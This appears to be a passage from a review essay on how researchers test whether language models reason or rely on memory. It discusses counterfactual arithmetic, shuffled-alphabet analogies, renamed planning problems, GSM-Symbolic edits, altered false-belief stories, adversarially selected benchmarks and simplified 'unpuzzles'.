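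The best evidence for memory comes from comparing the changed bases with each other. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in the rarely used bases 9 and 11. If difficulty alone explained the results, base 16 should have been among the worst, since it needs six extra digits, written as letters. Similarly, GPT-4 did best on the altered guitar tuning that guitarists use most.

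Wu and colleagues make a weaker argument about longer numbers. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell slowly in base 10 and much faster in the other bases, which they attribute to memorisation. But a higher error rate per column in those bases would have the same effect, because small errors add up over more columns, as they do in long puzzles. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain the model's accuracy on longer sums in base 10. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough to store, but 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. A model that adds four-digit numbers well in base 10 probably uses a procedure, though that procedure may be specific to base 10.

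Many people learn addition in a way that is tied to base 10. A child who carries by rote can add any two numbers written in base 10 but may be unable to add in base 9, and her teacher would not normally say that she can't add. Wu and colleagues allow for this when they write of "narrow, non-transferable procedures" and say that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. Their results support the claim that these models added in a way that was partly tied to base 10, but not the claim that the models could not add.

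Wu and colleagues offer a hypothesis about how people would perform, but no data. They accept that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules in a fixed time, but suggest that people have the competence to adapt and would show it if they had time to think and revise. They acknowledge in a footnote that their own test may not have given the models enough room to do the same. They also concede that the familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task may differ in difficulty. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. Producing a melody in a new key may take two steps, recalling the tune in its usual key and then shifting it, while producing it in the original key takes one.

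More recent models still sometimes answer by the familiar rules when a task changes them. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. When the problems came with rules that contradicted common knowledge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper concludes that such models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge". That is too strong for models that were right more than a third of the time, unless many of the recited answers happened to be correct.

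Wrong answers can show whether a solver used the old rule or made a slip while following the new one, but a score that marks both simply as wrong loses this distinction. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the addition prompt from Wu and colleagues and prints several responses to 66 + 50 in base 7. One gives 116, the base-10 sum. Others reach the correct answer, 146, either by carrying sevens or by converting both numbers to base 10, adding them and converting back. An answer of 116 is a clear sign of the old rule, while 145 would more likely be a slip by a solver following the new one.

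### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

The longest argument over a counterfactual task concerns letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a simple setting for studying how people make analogies. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter was replaced by the next one in the alphabet.

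In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, and the psychologists concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without training for the task.

Within months, Damian Hodel and Jevin West published the first challenge, *Response* (2023). They shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt, and on some problems moved the letters by two places instead of one. GPT-3's performance declined significantly, while people's stayed high. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported a similar result in early 2024.

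In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the new problems also tested counting. For example, the prompt for one of their items prints all 26 letters in a shuffled order that includes *k w b f z t* and, later, *q a h v g m*. The solver must then say what *k w b f* should change to if *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*.

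The first three letters stay the same. The last letter changes from *v* to *m*, which comes two places after *v* in this alphabet. The letter two places after *f* is *t*, so the answer is *k w b t*. A solver has to find *v* in the list, count the places to *m*, then find *f* and count the same number of places from there. Language models of the time were known to be bad at counting items in a list, so Webb and colleagues argued that a model could understand the analogy and still give the wrong letter.

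They tested this by giving GPT-4 a tool that let it write and run short programs, without telling it to use the tool for counting. GPT-4 often did so anyway. It looked up each letter's position, found that the last one had gone up by two, and applied the same change to the new string. GPT-4 did worse than the people in the study when it didn't have the tool, and about as well as they did when it had it. The error counts in the paper's supplement imply that, with the tool, it solved 40 of 60 problems with one-place steps and 30 of 60 with two-place steps.

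Webb and colleagues told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with the tool had no such limit and typically reasoned at length before answering. The version with the tool also ran at a different temperature setting, and when it declined to answer, the experimenters asked again until it did. The improvement might therefore have come from counting by program, from writing out the steps, or from both. A third group of runs, with written reasoning but no programs, would have largely separated these two effects.

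One detail does suggest that counting was the difficulty. On ten of the problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a two-place step. It got nine wrong, each time taking the step to be one place without using a program to measure it. It used a program to measure the step in the tenth and got that one right. Ten problems are a very small sample, and GPT-4 chose when to run a program, but on these problems the error was in measuring a distance.

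Webb and colleagues also examined the wrong answers. In one problem, *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*, and the solver must change *h r q a j* in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, which begins *x y l k w* and later contains *j r q a h*, so the answer is *j r q a h*. But the first change also fits a simpler rule, "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives *h a q r j*. That answer counts as an error, though it is a reasonable analogy. Of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with the tool, 23 followed a valid alternative rule of this kind.

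### The critics' answer

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) published a larger study, with a rebuttal, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that November. They recruited 263 people online and gave each of them 14 problems, drawn from the ordinary alphabet, alphabets with between two and twenty letters out of place, and invented alphabets of symbols. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given the same kinds of problems. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4% on the simplest problems, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger, and worst with symbols.

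The human advantage was large only on easy analogies, and people were less robust on harder ones. When the target string differed from the example in one further way, such as running backwards, their average fell to 35.8%, compared with 27.1% for GPT-4. They too did substantially worse when symbols replaced letters.

Lewis and Mitchell deny that a solver has to number the letters. A solver can see what follows *b* without knowing that it is the sixth letter of the shuffled alphabet. They say a solver needs only the idea of a successor and the ability to apply it to the given alphabet, and that this abstract understanding is what they set out to test. They add that counting positions goes against the purpose of the domain, which Hofstadter and Mitchell designed to exclude arithmetic. They also point out that the programs helped less on the problem types where numbers are less useful. The error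 counts support this, since GPT-4 with the tool solved none of the 20 problems that required repairing a broken sequence, although 16 of its 20 answers followed a valid alternative rule.

Their strongest evidence is a comprehension check like the one for base 9. They showed each model an alphabet and asked which letter came next, or which came before. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, in both shuffled and symbol alphabets. It named the previous one 97% of the time when the letters involved had moved, and every time with symbols. Even if a problem needed four lookups, each with an independent 97% chance of success, GPT-4 would get all four right 89% of the time. Trouble finding a neighbouring letter therefore cannot explain why it scored so badly on the simplest problems, especially those with symbols. The older GPT-3 is different, because it found the next letter only 82%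 of the time when letters had moved. At that rate, four lookups would all succeed only 45% of the time.

But in the check, GPT-4 had to do only one lookup, and the question told it which one. In the analogy, it had to find the rule, decide which lookup to make, carry it out, and give the answer without writing out intermediate steps. Lewis and Mitchell did not try chain-of-thought prompts or reasoning models. They justify this by pointing out that Webb and colleagues made their original claim about simple prompts. That is a fair reply to the claim, but it leaves open whether GPT-4 lacked the ability or needed to write out intermediate steps to use it.

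Lewis and Mitchell ran a second experiment, which should make both sides more cautious. It used digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers that follow a pattern, with one cell left blank for the solver to fill in. They changed the matrices in two ways, by moving the blank from its usual place in the last cell and by replacing the digits with symbols.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
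|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Unfamiliar symbols barely lowered the models' scores on the matrices, though they had lowered them a great deal on the letter strings. The likely reason is that the letter strings depend on the order of the symbols, while the symbol matrices did not, because Lewis and Mitchell had left out the patterns in which the digits go up or down. This fits the view of Webb and colleagues that the obstacle was working with an unfamiliar order. However, moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points, even though this involved no counting and GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine cases. Supplying the last item may be easiest for a model that produces text from left to right. Having to fill a blank elsewhere could therefore be an auxiliary demand, but it isn't the one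 that Webb and colleagues proposed.

Millière and Rathkopf take a middle position. They argue that people don't assign numbers to the letters but still have to keep track of how many steps to take, which they can do easily by glancing back at the printed alphabet. People and models therefore face the same demand, but it may cause only the models to fail. This argument is convincing for two-place steps but less convincing for the simplest problems, where the solver takes one step.

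Together, the two sides have shown that GPT models from 2022 to 2024 were much less reliable than people at easy analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that GPT-4 came close to human scores once it could write out its reasoning and run programs. The second finding refutes the claim that GPT-4 had no capacity for such analogies. The claim that the models matched people on simple prompts in general is still false, because they did worse than people on these variants.

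Scoring each letter of the answer separately would have shown more precisely where the models failed. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this for small open models with the ordinary alphabet. After two examples of a rule that replaces the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet, Google's Gemma got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, but it always got the third letter right, which the rule leaves unchanged. Gemma had plainly learned which part of the string to copy but usually failed to work out the new letter, which is a much narrower failure than being unable to solve the analogy.

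### Blocksworld under other names

In planning research, the usual counterfactual task changes only words. Blocksworld is close to the block puzzle that Apple used, but *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a version with four separate actions (picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking) in which the solver can hold only one block at a time. PlanBench, a set of planning tests that researchers at Arizona State University developed in 2022, includes both Blocksworld and a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld.

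Suppose three blocks are on a table and the goal is to have *a* on *b*. The plan is to pick up *a* and stack it on *b*. In the disguised version, "pick up" becomes "forgive", "stack" becomes "borrow", a block with nothing on it is "quiet", and a solver with an empty hand is "idle". Under the renamed rules, an idle solver may forgive a quiet object, and the plan is to forgive *a* and then borrow *a* from *b*. This reads like nonsense, but each new word stands for exactly one old word, so every legal plan in one version translates into a legal plan of the same length in the other. A conventional planning program, which works only with the formal rules, solves both equally well.

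The renamed version has the same logic but takes a reader more work. Anyone who has handled a pile of books knows that the one at the bottom won't come out first. In the renamed version, the solver has to work that out from the rules while keeping track of a dozen words that are meaningless or misleading. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) distinguishes the two cases, with "deceptive" names in one version and non-specific names in the other. With deceptive names, the solver must also ignore what the words usually mean.

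For *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the PlanBench group asked 50 people to solve one problem each in the plain version of Blocksworld, after reading the rules and seeing an example. Thirty-nine of them (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. This baseline doesn't show how many of the 50 would have succeeded on the renamed version, where actions have names like "forgive" and "borrow", so it can't show that a model that fails that version is failing at something people can do.

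The models of 2023 solved almost no planning problems once the terms were renamed, and some solved none. OpenAI's o1 did much better in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, who had long been among the firmest sceptics about planning in language models, tested it on their own benchmark, PlanBench. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) called the results "a quantum improvement" but said that o1, a large reasoning model (LRM), was still far from saturating the benchmark. A companion paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), described earlier language models as roughly "approximate retrievers" and o1 as apparently trained to be an approximate reasoner.

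Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) give the fullest record since then in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they revised in 2026 to add Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, by comparison, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. For the disguised version, they replaced every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

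| Solver | Ordinary names (of 360) | Random strings (of 360) | Change | Blocksworld alone (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – | 0, then 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% | 3, then 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% | 19, then 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% | 28, then 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% | 21, then 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% | 35, then 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% | 34, then 31 |
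| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0 | 29, then 29 |

When the problems were disguised, GPT-4.1 could no longer solve any of them, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months later, solved 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the competition-winning planner on problems with no meaningful words. A study that tested only GPT-4.1 would have had apparently perfect evidence that language models plan by recognising words.

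Gemini 3.1 Pro might still have solved the disguised problems by remembering the originals. Corrêa and colleagues read its chains of thought and found that it often recognised the original domain, identifying a box-pushing puzzle, for example, from the structure of its rules. It did so consistently in four domains, including Blocksworld, and never in the other four. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have hurt its performance much more in the domains it did not recognise. But the number of problems it solved fell by 5% in those domains, from 141 to 134, and by 7% in the domains it recognised, from 104 to 97.

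Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Running out of tokens may explain some of the remaining gap.

Renaming still lowers scores substantially in some settings. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the terms in Blocksworld a few at a time. As the share of renamed terms went from none to all, the language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused to try. The extra failures came from actions that it wrote in the wrong form or that the rules did not allow at that point. Debnath and colleagues conclude that a model's success depends on vocabulary independently of how hard the planning is. If so, the lower score reflects reading as much as planning, and the model reached 40% under complete renaming without the help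 of familiar words.

### When a changed rule isolates generality

Changing a rule tests generality best when the two variants being compared are equally hard and differ mainly in how familiar they are. Bases 8 and 9 come close, because the sums are about the same length and carrying works the same way, but only base 8 is common in computing. A model that does much better in base 8 is therefore probably relying on what it has seen before. Comparing base 9 with base 10 is less useful, because in base 9 the model must also follow a new instruction that conflicts with a practised habit.

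The result is harder to interpret when the new rule gives the solver extra work, such as finding places in an unfamiliar order or remembering a dozen meaningless words. Checking comprehension one step at a time helps, as it did with GPT-4 and the symbol alphabets, but it doesn't show that the model can do several such steps unprompted and without writing anything down. If the gap shrinks when the model has more room to write out its work, the model had a usable procedure and the new rule made it harder to carry out.

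Success on a variant is more informative than failure. When Gemini 3.1 Pro solves a competition problem made of random strings and shows no sign of recognising the domain, memory is a poor explanation. Memory would be a better explanation if the variant were easy to translate back into the familiar problem. Wu and colleagues worried that a model could turn an odd premise about headphones into the familiar one about dogs, solve that from memory, and then put the headphones back.

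## Adding distractors, small edits and selected failures

Maya's teacher could also keep the multiplication and change only the words around it. He could turn the apples in a problem into pears, or mention that five of the pears are small. Such edits seem to add almost no work, so failing after one seems like stronger evidence of a missing ability than failing to add in base 9. Whether it is stronger depends on how the researcher chose the problems and whether the edited problem still has one clear answer.

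### New names and numbers

The best-known study of such edits is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). It starts from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. Researchers use GSM8K so widely that its answers may have leaked into the models' training data. The Apple team turned 100 of the problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and set conditions that kept each answer a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Each prompt included eight worked examples and an instruction to think step by step.

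GSM-Symbolic also makes some problems longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longer version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the price to $18. A final set, GSM-NoOp, adds statements that sound relevant but should not affect the answer.

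| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

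Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that scores fall because current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead copy reasoning steps from their training data. The fall in scores when clauses are added is weak evidence for this, because each clause adds steps where a model can make a mistake. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored slightly higher with the two extra clauses than without them.

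The new names and numbers are a better test of the hypothesis, but they lowered most models' scores by only a few points. A score on 100 problems is a rough measurement. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the originals, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 80% to 93%. Its score on the new versions, 82.1%, is within that range. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) ran a significance test on each of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. When they took one model from each family and tested the group together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

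Two of those four significant results may be clerical errors. In the Apple team's results table, the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B have identical scores and standard deviations on the new problems, although one had solved 50 of the originals and the other 33. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a score, although they had solved 61 and 74. The basic versions of these two models account for one of the three significant declines and the only significant improvement.

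The new problems also contain bigger numbers. In the Apple team's printed example, the child in the original problem has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models correctly added numbers of different sizes. From this they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is not far short of the model's total drop of 5.9 points, though one template may not represent the other 99. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

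Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the arithmetic too. They extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. If a problem takes about four equations, that difference would lower the score by about two points. The model's score fell by eight, so arithmetic errors alone don't explain the drop.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver that understands a problem should get every renamed copy right and one that doesn't should get every copy wrong, so any mixture of right and wrong answers is a sign that understanding is missing. They add that they would not expect so much variation from a schoolchild with real mathematical understanding,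 though they tested no schoolchildren. A pupil who slips on one problem in twenty would get about 47 or 48 of 50 copies right, and her teacher would not conclude from the two or three mistakes that she can't reason.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that does not treat 50 copies of one problem as 50 independent problems. Eight models showed a significant change. Controlling for the size of the numbers removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. Five of the eight showed no significant change under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of a worked answer. For most of these models, then, results with new names and numbers give little support to a claim about reasoning. But with only 100 original problems to compare against,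 the analysis could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

### A clause that should change nothing

The irrelevant statements had a much larger effect, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse with them. In the most quoted example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and a version of Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

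A reader could defend that answer. People who write word problems rarely include irrelevant details, so a pupil might assume that the five small kiwis don't count. Other errors can't be defended this way. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

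In another *GSM-Symbolic* test, Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight worked examples in the prompt with eight whose problems each included an irrelevant statement and whose solutions ignored it. If the models had merely been unsure whether such statements counted, these examples should have helped. Llama 3 8B did no better with them, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Uncertainty about the question is therefore a poor explanation for these two small models' errors.

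It looks more plausible for larger and newer models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 retest with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the retest used 945 new ones, for which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the irrelevant statements. On the full set, scores fell almost as much as they had in 2024. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 statements to be truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, scores fell by at most two points, which could be due to chance.

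GPT-4o was tested in both the 2024 study and the retest, and its drop also disappeared on the 117 problems. At least for GPT-4o, then, the difference came from the choice of problems, not from progress since 2024. The post concludes that the models had reasonably guessed what the questioner meant.

That conclusion relies heavily on the judge, GPT-5.5, which may find a statement ambiguous for the same reason that other language models mishandle it. Removing such problems would make the drop vanish even if every person found them clear. In one rejected statement, some items were on sale for €12 each last month, a detail many people would ignore when asked about today's price. A second model, used as a check, kept 36% of the problems, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so the two often disagreed, although the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Giving the rejected problems to people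 would show whether they are ambiguous.

Some distractors are plainly irrelevant to the calculation. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests models on generated word problems about people who give, eat and swap apples, mixed with sentences such as a remark that somebody is generous and likes to share food. Such a remark gives no reason to subtract anything. With two irrelevant people in the problem, adding 60 of these sentences lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 75% to 45% and o1's from 50% to 45%. With four, R1 fell from 65% to 25% and o1 from 40% to 25%. Each setting had only 20 problems. The results show that irrelevant text still lowered the scores of reasoning models from the winter of 2024–25, but this may be because the 60 sentences made the problems much longer.

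### False-belief stories with one fact changed

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and know. In a common test for children, an experimenter shows a child that a crayon box contains sweets, then asks what someone who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. A child who answers "crayons" has distinguished the other person's belief from her own knowledge.

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski gave written versions of such tests to language models and reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 continued the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", giving that word a probability of 99%.

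Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the facts so that Sam would no longer be fooled. GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate":

- with a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent,
- 98% when Sam couldn't read,
- 97% when a friend whom Sam believed had told her to ignore the label and that the bag held popcorn,
- 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

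Four edits to a second story had similar results. In the story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. One edit changed the question to where Mark thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 answered "basket" with 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

Most of these edits make the task easier, because the character no longer has a false belief and the solver only has to say where the popcorn or the cat is. A model that answers "chocolate" anyway seems to be completing a familiar kind of story. Ullman concluded that models like GPT-3.5 "haven't learned yet anything like Theory-of-Mind".

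His own results include an exception. When the story about the transparent bag ended with "She loves eating" instead of "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the correct answer, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the model favoured chocolate, because the prompt contained an accidental double space. If a stray space can reverse an answer, the result on one story is weak evidence for or against theory of mind.

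A model could also fail the transparent-bag story because it misses a fact about bags. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered that story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that somebody who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Whether this failure counts against the models depends on how a researcher defines the target ability. Ullman counts knowing what people can see as part of theory of mind, and notes that young children understand it. A researcher testing only the ability to keep two people's beliefs apart would call that knowledge an auxiliary demand.

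Ullman did not test people on his edited stories, and GPT-3.5 had to continue each story immediately, without a chain of thought. Later models have done better on the standard stories. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 performed at a human level on false-belief tasks in a 2024 collection, but that large models still sometimes failed when researchers reworded or altered a more complicated story about what one character thinks another believes.

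Ullman makes a more general argument for giving failures extra weight. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly and then fails at 213 × 261. He says we shouldn't average the results and report 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that the machine has memorised a table. That is a fair suspicion, but 213 × 261 is also a much longer calculation, and plenty of people who can multiply would get it wrong in their heads. His edited stories support his argument better than this example, because they are no harder than the originals.

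### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) tested models with a two-sentence problem that gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters, then asks how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. They used four versions that differed only in the numbers and in whether the brothers or sisters came first, and gave GPT-4 each version 60 times.

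GPT-4 was right nearly every time when the question gave four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when it gave four sisters and one brother. This happened whether the model was prompted to think carefully or to print only the answer. A difference that large in 60 attempts can't be due to chance. GPT-4 also wasn't just adding the two numbers in the question, because that would have given the right answer in the version it failed.

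To find out which part of the problem models were failing on, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the family the same and changed the question. They asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. Models did well on all three, so the arithmetic, the wording and the basic family relations were not the obstacle. That leaves the step of seeing the family from the brother's side and counting Alice among his sisters. Control questions like these rule out several auxiliary demands at once, which a single score on the original problem could not do.

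Nezhurina and colleagues put "complete reasoning breakdown" in their study's subtitle, but they say in the text that they do not conclude reasoning is entirely absent. The largest models answered correctly well above 0% of the time, and most of their correct answers came with correct reasoning. The study's evidence supports the claim that the models reasoned unreliably. Performance also swung strongly between versions of the problem in two reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the weakness persisted after GPT-4.

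One problem, however well controlled, can't show how common such weaknesses are. Anyone who looks for a simple question that a model gets wrong will probably find one, and a collection of such questions will make the model look much worse at simple questions than it is.

### Keeping the items that a model fails

Building a benchmark from the questions one model failed can severely distort comparisons with other models. Suppose models A and B each solve 900 of 1,000 problems, and their errors are independent. A researcher publishes the 100 problems that A failed as a new benchmark. A scores 0% on it, while B scores about 90% because its errors are independent of A's, even though the two models did equally well on the full set.

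Suppose a researcher keeps only the problems that an AI system fails, and a person solves 90% of them. The published result is that people score 90% and the AI system scores 0%. If the researcher had instead kept the problems that the person failed, the scores would have been reversed. Keeping test items because a particular model fails them is called adversarial selection.

Real errors are rarely independent. If B also fails half of the problems that A fails, perhaps because the two models learned from similar text, B will score 50%. A's score on a second attempt at the same 100 problems would depend on why it failed the first time. If its errors were random slips, it would get about 90%. If they came from a lasting weakness, it would fail again, and the researcher would have found something worth studying. The zero on its own doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the researcher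 guaranteed it by choosing problems that A had failed.

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a large benchmark built with a milder form of adversarial selection. Its items test common sense with a blank to be filled by one of two words. An item might read "The cup didn't fit in the box because the _ was too small", with the choices "cup" and "box". Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 items, and other workers checked that the sentences were not ambiguous to people. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how a program then reduced the set. RoBERTa, a language model of the time, converted each item into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data, predicted the right word from those numbers alone. The program discarded items that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until 12,282 were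 left.

The procedure sensibly aims to remove accidental clues that workers leave when they write thousands of sentences, such as a word that usually goes with the right answer. A classifier that succeeds without any common sense has probably found such a clue. But the program couldn't distinguish items with clues from items that were easy because RoBERTa's numbers already represented the sentence's meaning, so it would have discarded both.

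*WinoWhat* (2025) reports that people scored 94% on WinoGrande and the best model of 2019 scored 79.1%. Models had scored over 90% on the older, much smaller test that inspired WinoGrande. The 15-point gap is accurate for these items, but it is not a fair estimate of how far the model was behind people in common sense, because a program had removed items that were easy for a model, while workers had screened out items that were unclear to people. Estimating how much this selection contributed to the gap would require scores for both people and models on the unfiltered set.

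Later models narrowed the gap. A system called UNICORN reached 91.2%, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which reports UNICORN's score, says it came "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning" and points out that many of the filtered items were not proper examples of the original kind of problem. The score doesn't show whether UNICORN had more common sense than its critics allowed, or whether it benefited because its errors differed from those of RoBERTa, the model used for the filtering.

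Researchers can also select failures without a program. Ullman says that he does not describe every case he tried, so his eight edits are examples of failure and cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. They are enough to refute a claim that GPT-3.5 handles such stories reliably, but showing that it lacks the ability altogether would also require explaining the stories it got right.

### Making a puzzle easier

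Suppose Maya's teacher has asked her 14 × 6 every morning for a month. One day he writes 14 × 1, and she answers 84. He has good reason to think she is reciting, because 14 × 1 is easier than the problem she usually gets right. If he had written 14 × 67 and she had failed, he could not have told whether she had been reciting or the new problem was too hard.

Failure on an altered puzzle is much stronger evidence of memorisation when the alteration makes the puzzle easier. Suppose a model that has memorised the answer to a puzzle fails the altered version 80% of the time. If the alteration makes the puzzle harder, a model with a sound general method might fail it 50% of the time, so a failure favours memorisation by only 1.6 to 1. If the alteration makes the puzzle trivial, the model with a sound method might fail only 5% of the time, so a failure favours memorisation by 16 to 1.

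Malek and colleagues used this idea to build a set of "unpuzzles". They took 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and changed a few characters or words in each to remove the difficulty. One of the original puzzles describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle asks whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

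The chameleons can't all end up the same colour. When two of different colours meet, their colours lose one member each and the third gains two, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For one colour to take over, the other two must both fall to zero, which makes the difference between them zero. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in steps of three. The unpuzzle changes the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15, the same as the number of yellow ones. Each purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

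| Model | Puzzles | Unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Every model did worse on the easy versions, though the gap was only 13 points for OpenAI's o3 and 62 for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. The wrong answers also suggest that the models were relying on memory. In 40 of its 97 answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong result with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 20 times.

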